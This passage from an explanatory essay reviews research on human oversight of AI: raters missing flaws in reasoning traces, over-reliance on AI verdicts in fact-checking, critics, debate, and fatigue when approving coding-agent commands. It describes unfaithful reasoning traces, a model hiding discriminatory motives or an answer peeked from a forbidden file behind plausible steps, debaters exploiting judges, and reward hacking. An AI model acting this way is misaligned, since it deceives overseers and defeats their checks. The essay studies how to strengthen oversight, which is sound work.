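| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

About 60% of people missed the gaps. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which wouldn't always be a mistake. But Park and colleagues also examined ordinary reasoning from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common error, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of the traces. People may therefore be least likely to catch the kind of error that models make most often.

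People reported far more errors when the verdict didn't match the label, whether the reasoning was flawed or sound. For contradictions, the gap in reported errors between flawed and sound reasoning was 51 percentage points when the verdict matched and 55 when it didn't. Mismatched verdicts seem to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad. Reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict does deserve some suspicion, though the labels only reflect what annotators thought.

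This is a problem for the idea that reasoning gives raters independent evidence. If raters approve the steps because they already like the conclusion, the trace adds little. People who missed an error also reported almost as much trust (an average of 3.12 on a seven-point scale) as people did when the reasoning was sound (3.23). Among people who noticed an error, the average was 1.99. These averages don't establish that noticing an error lowered trust, because more trusting people may look less carefully.

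People also reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5% of cases) than when it was neutral (47.0%), though they trusted the system equally in both conditions. These figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be a reduction in false alarms.

Better instructions might help raters notice missing steps. When AI judges were asked a general question about errors, they caught 31% of missing steps. Giving them a list of possible error types raised this to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Asking specifically about missing steps raised it to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. This study didn't test the same instructions on people, but any company that employs raters could do so cheaply.

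### Whether the trace is a true record

A model can write a convincing derivation that has little to do with how it got the answer. Suppose it finds the answer to a problem in a file it wasn't supposed to open, then writes ten sound steps that lead to the same number. A rater who checks all ten will find nothing wrong.

Palod and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues as evidence that models' reasoning traces don't always reflect what produced their answers. They also cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces with no meaningful content. The 2022 experiments, in which some right answers followed wrong steps, are consistent with this, although some of those mistakes may have canceled out or not affected the answer.

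Lim and colleagues accept that traces may be unfaithful, but they study them as aids to checking an answer and do not claim that the traces reveal how the model reasoned. This is a good reply in mathematics, where a proof's validity does not depend on how its author found it. In the example of the forbidden file, the rater would be right to conclude that the number is correct, but wrong to conclude that the model had solved the problem or that it had stayed out of the file.

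The case for showing reasoning is stronger when raters want to check an answer than when they want to know a model's intentions. Still, if a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, raters should take that seriously as evidence of bad intentions, because it is hard to see why the model would write it otherwise. A reasoning trace with no such plan is much weaker evidence of good intentions.

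Outside mathematics, a list of true statements can support a conclusion without being the reason for it. A model might reject a job applicant because of their nationality but mention only their lack of experience in its reasoning. Every sentence of that reasoning might be true, and a rater could check them all without discovering the discrimination. Running the same application again with a different nationality might reveal it.

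## The case for giving raters AI help

With test results, action traces and reasoning traces, the rater still has to do all the checking. When an output is too long or too difficult for one person to check, another AI could do part of the work. It could point out a flaw in a long contract, like the critic mentioned earlier, or find the source of a disputed figure, so that the rater has much less to check.

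An AI assistant can give the rater a verdict on the answer and explain it. It can also write a critique, listing flaws for the rater to confirm or dismiss, or fetch search results and quotations without giving a verdict. Alternatively, two AIs can debate by arguing for opposite answers. The choice matters because a rater who can't judge an answer may not be able to judge an explanation of it either, and may adopt the AI's verdict. In that case, the developer has paid for a human rating that only duplicates the AI's.

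Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind warned in the talk *Scalable Oversight* that average accuracy can hide raters' over-reliance on AI help, because the help can raise the average while making raters less accurate when the assistant is wrong.

### Sending people the hard cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Bridgers and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested AI help with fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

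The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It works like this:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which software checks against the search results word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

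The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted reports and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence is the share of the remaining reports with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining reports have the verdict "accurate", the confidence is about 0.61.

The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Crowdworkers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, so replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs would have made the ratings less accurate. But the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI scored 60.5%, while the human majority scored 71.3%.

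Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. The benefit of routing sentences this way is

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

or 280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%), which is about 1.6 percentage points. That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small, but people had to rate only 15% of the sentences to produce it, and neither people nor the AI could match it alone.

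The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Routing also doesn't catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. The AI's accuracy implies about 236 errors, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people checked, so no person saw the other 125 or so. A developer who uses this method needs to send people some of the confident verdicts too, at least to check whether the confidence scores are still reliable.

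### Nine forms of help

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people judge the sentences it was itself bad at judging. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people, all of whom could search the web. One group got no help, and the other nine each saw different material from the assistant. Of those nine, one saw only search results, one saw search results and the selected quotations, and six saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last saw two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

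The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
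| Two opposing reports | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right and worse than chance when it was wrong. Those effects nearly canceled out, so the overall figure looks harmless. For raters who saw the quotations without a verdict, accuracy improved less when the AI was right but didn't fall when it was wrong.

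Evidence from an assistant with the wrong verdict didn't mislead anyone. This can happen because an AI can find the right web page and misread it, while a rater who sees only the quotation still has a chance to read it correctly.

Quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy over all 280 sentences (p = 0.023). This is moderate evidence at best, because with nine forms compared, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low even if none of them had any effect. There is stronger evidence that verdicts can do harm. When raters saw the AI's verdicts along with the quotations and reasoning, their accuracy dropped on the sentences the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). Verdicts shown alone did not cause a significant drop.

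The harm occurred even though the interface told raters in several places that the report could be misleading. It also persisted in a separate run, where the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than raters without help, so the problem isn't just a lack of effort.

Every form of help also made raters slower. Search results alone slowed them the most, probably because there was so much to read. The two opposing reports contained twice as much text as any other form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored them.

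### When raters get better

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from routing the low-confidence sentences to people who saw search results and quotations. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers reopened the experiment to everyone who had taken part before. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. But the 89.3% for routing without help came from the first round, when most raters were new to the task. The two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3% therefore combines the effect of the quotations with the effect of practice.

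A later round better separates the effect of routing from that of quotations. Its raters came from the same pool, and by then unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Some of that rise may reflect who chose to come back. Routing to these raters without help reached 90.3%, and routing with quotations reached 90.5%, so by then the quotations added only 0.2 percentage points.

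The assistant's full report now made raters less accurate overall. On the low-confidence sentences, practiced raters scored 74.1% without help and 70.0% with the report, including its verdicts and confidence scores. A rater who has become good at a task can lose more accuracy by deferring to an assistant that is right only 60% of the time.

So the study supports routing more strongly than any form of help. Routing improved accuracy in every round. Quotations helped inexperienced raters but made little difference to experienced ones, so a developer who tests an assistant on new recruits may misjudge how much it will help permanent staff. The assistant is also several generations old. A better one would leave fewer sentences for people, and a developer would have to measure again whether people still beat it on those.

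### Explanations against passages

Earlier research had found the same danger in explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims based on Wikipedia. Other people had written the claims to be as deceptive as possible, and half were false. The explanations came from ChatGPT, which was given ten retrieved passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

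| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with neither. Explanations were also faster, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT scored 78% on its own, so a developer could have gotten more accurate labels by using it without human raters. When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than they did with no help.

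Showing people arguments both for and against a claim removed most of this over-reliance, but it made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, while the argument for it repeated the false rank and cited Wikipedia. A reader without the source has no good way to choose between them.

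Giving people both the passages and the explanation didn't combine the advantages of the two. They took as long as people who had only the passages, and when the explanation was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 54% for the passages-only group. With 16 people per group, that gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the passages protected people from wrong explanations.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model and a more ordinary task. An AI had filled in a table from news articles about endangered animals, with entries such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some entries with plausible errors, so that about 30% were wrong. They gave 162 people either the full article, the three passages that best matched the entry, or an AI's explanation of why the entry was correct.

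| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per entry | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in accuracy are small and not statistically significant. The last row, which follows approximately from the two above it, is far more worrying. People who read the AI's explanation accepted about three times as many wrong entries as people who read passages. Their accuracy was still similar because most entries were correct, and they accepted nearly all of those.

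J, which measures how useful verdicts are for training, was about 0.65 with either the full article or the three short passages, but 0.39 with the explanation. The passages also saved more than a quarter of the time compared with the full article. But on entries that summarized a longer part of the text, people with the full article were the most accurate, presumably because the three passages sometimes left out what they needed.

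The explanations in this experiment were one-sided by design because the researchers asked the AI to justify every entry, right or wrong. The AI sometimes explained why an entry was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. An assistant that was free to disagree might have done less damage.

### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence can't help a rater who doesn't look at it. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened enough of the evidence, so their results apply only to raters who do open enough of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) counted how often people looked. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that participants could open on the same page with a click. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more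 research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

Of the 208 people, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same page probably explains much of the difference. But people who know they are in a study and have only eight claims to judge may also be more diligent than a rater judging their two-hundredth claim of the week.

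Explanations led participants to read less. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% when the explanation described the AI's uncertainty and 57% when it justified the verdict.

Yet the explanations didn't increase over-reliance. Participants used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with a justification and 32.1% with an account of the uncertainty, but the differences were not significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that their explanations did less harm because they quoted the documents, so readers could compare the explanations with the documents. Some participants said they had caught errors in the AI's logic this way.

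This result conflicts with the other fact-checking studies less than it seems to, because all of Warren's participants saw the AI's verdict, including those who got no explanation. The experiment shows that a well-sourced explanation does little further harm once people have seen the verdict. It didn't test hiding the verdict, which was the change that mattered for inexperienced raters at Google DeepMind.

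For fact-checking, the safest default is to show raters the sources and withhold the AI's verdict, at least until they record their own. This default is less certain for other tasks. A quotation can settle whether an animal study took place in Scotland, but there may be no passage to quote that shows whether a program has a security flaw.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

A critique suits such tasks better because it shows the rater where to look, and confirming a bug is usually much quicker than finding one.

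*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. When the researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, it found hundreds of errors that the raters had missed, although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

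According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. OpenAI said it was starting to build similar critics into its labeling for RLHF.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. A rater who believes an invented bug will reject good code, and one who investigates it wastes time. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they mainly filtered out its false alarms and found few bugs it had missed.

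Developers can partly control how a critic trades missed bugs against invented ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes a search method that generates many critiques and scores them, with a setting that favors either longer lists with more spurious problems or shorter lists with fewer. A longer list may be better for training, as long as raters have time to check it. They can dismiss an invented bug, but they will probably approve code with a real bug that neither they nor the critic noticed.

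CriticGPT is more than two years old, and newer critics surely find more bugs. They are therefore more useful, but their critiques are harder for humans to filter, because the remaining disputes will be about subtler problems.

### Debate and its record with human judges

A critic may be wrong or dishonest, and a rater may be unable to tell. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed addressing this problem with debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method works if debaters do systematically better by being right than by being eloquent.

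Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, often a wrong one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early results, which were mixed. Short debates about long stories did not make people more accurate. Debate beat consultancy in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

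The 2023 study also suggests why debate can help. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can quote that evidence.

Later results with human judges have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The largest drop, from 65.5% to 52.6%, came when a single AI consultant argued against people who began with mainstream beliefs and talked many of them out of correct answers.

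Carro and colleagues tested less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft and the safety of "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and no secret information. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

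The improvement from 41% to 57.6% is probably real but smaller than it looks. The percentages appear to correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers out of 92. People who begin at 41% on two-option questions would tend to rise toward 50% if they just guessed again, and 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers pooled several judges' votes and gave some more weight than others.

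The same debates helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. This is a modest argument for keeping people involved, since a format that helps human judges may not help the AI models that replace them.

If a developer trains on verdicts from debates, the debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which this happened with an AI judge, and another in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the AI became stronger relative to its overseer.

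### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Consultancy is fairly easy to beat when the experimenter makes the consultant lie half the time. Real assistants are usually right, so a rater who always agrees with one will score well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers should compare any form of help with simply deferring to the AI.

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them, over several weeks, 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half of the participants also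 received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The research questions made no significant difference. People who received them got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. After about 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which got 75%.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their comments suggest that they looked for contradictions and, when they found none, took that as support for the answer. One participant wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." In fields they didn't know, they could easily have read a contradiction without recognizing it. The help was also poor. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong and considered only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

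Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model. The model alone scored 75%, people who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%.

They also reexamined a well-known 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with an AI beat both unaided people and the AI on difficult test questions. On the general-knowledge questions, correct answers came after shorter conversations, and accuracy was highest when people didn't chat at all. These findings cast doubt on the earlier impression that people succeeded by cross-examining the AI. The pattern would make sense if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy works well while people still know things the AI doesn't, but it provides no check on the answers they can't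 judge, and their share grows as the AI improves.

Google DeepMind's routing method also relies on people knowing things that the AI doesn't. The freelancers had to work out for themselves when to distrust GPT-4, but Google DeepMind's method sent crowdworkers only the sentences that the AI was unsure about. The crowdworkers did better than the AI on those sentences, even without help.

### Designing better help

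Much of the AI help was crude, so these failures don't prove that AI help can't work. Google DeepMind's assistant had not been trained to argue for both sides before the researchers used it for debate. GPT-4 wrote research questions for the freelancers without training on which questions help people find mistakes. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several turns, or about expert judges.

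Based on these experiments, designers could place sources on the same page as the answer, as Warren and colleagues did, and hide the verdict until the rater has committed to one. Irons and colleagues propose letting people choose between passages and the full text, which would help with entries that three passages can't cover. Jain and colleagues suggest assistants that teach raters to do the task better. This may be the most promising idea, at least until raters stop improving, because practice raised unaided accuracy by more than any form of help did.

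In 2026, researchers who had worked on this problem at Google DeepMind left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that is recruiting in London with $11 million in initial funding from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. It plans to spend its first six months building better "judges", meaning people, AIs or combinations of them that assess whether an AI's behavior is correct and aligned. Most researchers who study oversight use AI models in place of human judges because they are cheaper and faster. Sampura's founders expect that for many years people will keep some strengths that AI lacks, and they think developers are neglecting those strengths. They hope these judges will later be used in training, testing and monitoring the most advanced models.

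The plan includes a leaderboard that compares judges, which requires correct answers that everyone can trust. It is easier to establish where an animal study took place than whether a chatbot is making a lonely user too dependent on it, because careful people may disagree about the latter. Jain and colleagues expect factual questions to become difficult too, because as AI models surpass the experts who supply the correct labels, it will be harder to tell whether the rater or the AI is wrong when they disagree.

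## How much evidence a rater can use

A developer could show raters the output, the test results, the action and reasoning traces, the sources and another AI's critique all at once. People disagree about whether that would help.

The argument for showing raters everything is that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. One outside address in a mailing list, or one estimated price in a long log, can decide the verdict, and raters can't ask about a fact they don't know exists. Leaving material out also gives power to whoever chooses what to omit, which is especially risky if the model being judged makes that choice.

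One reason to show raters only selected evidence is that they have limited time and attention. Evidence they don't read doesn't help them, and it may distract them from the part that matters. A compromise is to show a short selection with a link to the full record, but raters may not open it. In the study of three short trace displays described earlier, participants went back to the full trace only 14 times over 108 judgments.

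### When extra information hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that extra information can make people worse at correcting an error. The 3,800 participants were members of the public, not raters, and they estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model added up fixed amounts for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

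In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same eight facts about each of twelve New York apartments. One group had no model. The others saw a model's predicted price, and half of them also saw the formula the model used.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the formula added value for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the price (p = 0.003), and people with no model overestimated the least. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. Results for a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, were mixed.

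Everyone saw the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, so people who also saw the formula had all the information the others had, yet they did worse. The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment with 800 people, half were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made estimates worse among people who got no warning. The warning improved estimates, and among people who got it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

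Instead of overloading people, seeing the formula might have made them trust the model more, and a warning would counter that too. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the simplest formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw none, which is some evidence against this explanation.

I don't think this supports showing raters as little as possible. The warning was extra information too, and it helped because it pointed to the error, while the formula drew attention away from the apartment. But a person or some software has to know what is unusual before writing the warning.

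### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, solve the task alone, or check the answer using whatever evidence the AI provides. On this account, evidence reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the task. If both take about the same effort, many people will accept the answer without doing either.

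The researchers tested this on 731 people recruited online, who used AI suggestions to make decisions rather than rating an AI. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than the bare suggestion, presumably because following them took so much work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent per correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

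Money did not have this effect in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier. Extra effort helps only if the evidence can settle the question. Anyone who checked the maze explanations could see the error, but an AI's argument for a false claim may still seem convincing after a careful reading.

Suppose 20% of an AI's answers are wrong, and a rater is willing to spend 15 minutes for each wrong answer caught. Checking an answer is then worth 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes of the rater's time.

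| Way of checking | Minutes per answer | Worth it to the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task alone | 12 | No |
| Read the full trace | 10 | No |
| Read selected evidence | 2 | Yes |

Checking an answer with the full trace takes two minutes less than solving the task, but the rater still accepts answers unchecked. Only the selection leads the rater to check them. If solving the task took one minute, the selection would be useless too, because the rater could check faster without it.

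If the AI improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, checking is worth only 45 seconds of the rater's time, so the rater stops reading even the selection. A better AI can therefore get less scrutiny, even though its remaining errors are likely to be harder to notice.

A developer could instead require raters to read the full trace. In eight hours, a rater could judge 48 answers with full traces or 240 with selections. If raters catch 90% of wrong answers with full traces and only 60% with selections, the rater would catch about 9 errors with the traces and 29 with the selections. But the 19 errors the rater missed with the selections might all depend on the same omitted fact, and a model could learn to make more of them. I would use selections for most answers and full traces for a random sample, to find out which errors raters miss when they see only selections.

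### How the display and the question shape the verdict

The choice of which facts to show raters can change their judgments, even when all the facts are true. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had 124 raters compare clips of a vehicle that earned points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. One group saw each clip's total points. Another saw its "regret", which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best ones available. A third saw neither number. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers, but seeing either one made their choices agree more with that measure (p < 0.01).

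The two standards can conflict. Winning the lottery earns a lot of points, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. A developer who shows raters one of these numbers therefore partly decides what counts as good behavior.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as useful. The usual formula for training a reward model assumes that raters choose by total points. If they judge the quality of the decisions instead, the reward model learns the wrong rewards from their choices. The developer can change the formula or, as these researchers propose, influence raters to choose the way it assumes.

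Real developers don't know the true scores needed to display the numbers, so the researchers also tried two practical methods. One was training raters to apply a standard. With ten people per group, this worked for both standards when raters stayed in the same game. When they moved to a new game, only the training on total points still had a significant effect. Raters trained on regret reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that calculating it tired them.

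The other method was to reword the question. Each group had nine people. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly toward total points. Asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, one rewording significantly moved raters toward a standard the researchers hadn't intended. Developers should test their wording before collecting thousands of verdicts with it.

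Raters' verdicts also depend on the format in which they give them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of human verdicts on the same chatbot answers: a rating from 1 to 7 for each answer, and a choice between two answers shown side by side. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of the inconsistency was mild. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Raters also disagree a lot when using the same format. A fourth person's choice matched the majority view of three others just 62.7% of the time, counting some ties as half a match. Ordinary disagreement between raters probably accounts for much of the inconsistency.

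The format still affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and side-by-side choices from GPT-3.5, trained a reward model on each, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks side by side with a reference model's answers, the picks from the model trained on choices won 45.1% of the time, and those from the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. That advantage disappeared when people rated each answer separately. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may overestimate the improvement.

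Raters also respond to what an agent did earlier. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. They scored each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it behaved acceptably for every group.

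| Behavior in the first two rounds | Average score for the same first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog behave worse praised the same step that everyone else punished. People seem to have scored the dog on how much it improved, and to have expected some improvement, since a dog that only repeated its acceptable behavior got a negative score.

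Showing raters an agent's history can therefore change their scores. If the developer wants to know how good a step is in itself, seeing earlier attempts may bias the raters. If raters do see the history, the training method should treat their scores as comparisons with the agent's current behavior, as the algorithm proposed by MacGlashan and colleagues does.

### Judging before seeing the advice

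Order also matters when the evidence includes an AI's verdict. One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test of this and two related methods on 199 people, who were again decision makers rather than raters. They had to look at a picture of a meal, identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

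Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how well participants found the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| What participants saw | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| AI suggestion at once | 8% | 64% |
| AI suggestion after a decision, a wait or a click | 27% | 48% |

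The delay helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who never saw its mistake. Accuracy across all the meals was almost the same with the delay (57%) as without it (56%), so people must have benefited less from good advice when they had to wait. The three methods didn't differ significantly, so it's unclear whether deciding first is any better than waiting.

Other results are mixed. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they saw the model, seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

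Unlike most decision makers, developers can record a rater's verdict both before and after the rater sees the advice. The first verdict is independent of the advice even if the rater then gives in to it. Comparing the two would also show how often the advice corrects raters and how often it misleads them.

Raters can also write down what happened before they judge it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 raters watched videos of two agents trying to repair harm, such as a spam email already sent. Before choosing between the agents, raters had to write down what each had completed, not just attempted. This should help with errors like the one in the pizza order described earlier, where a participant believed the agent's log instead of looking in the cart.

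### Routine approval

Much of the recent evidence on fatigue comes from people who supervise coding agents. These agents often stop to ask permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. This high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe.

A better test is whether people refuse an unsafe command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

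The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Fatigue also may not explain the whole decline, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who have barely started.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the company benefits commercially when its agent interrupts people less. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the check blocks safe ones.

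Reviewers of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that human reviewers of AI agents' code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that habit explains this better than earned trust, because trust alone shouldn't make people inspect less closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of how closely people inspect code, and reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code got better.

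People's own reports make fatigue plausible. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, much as the cost-benefit account predicts.

Approval prompts often make checking laborious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. To make an informed decision, the user would have to read the script, and might have to do this many times a day.

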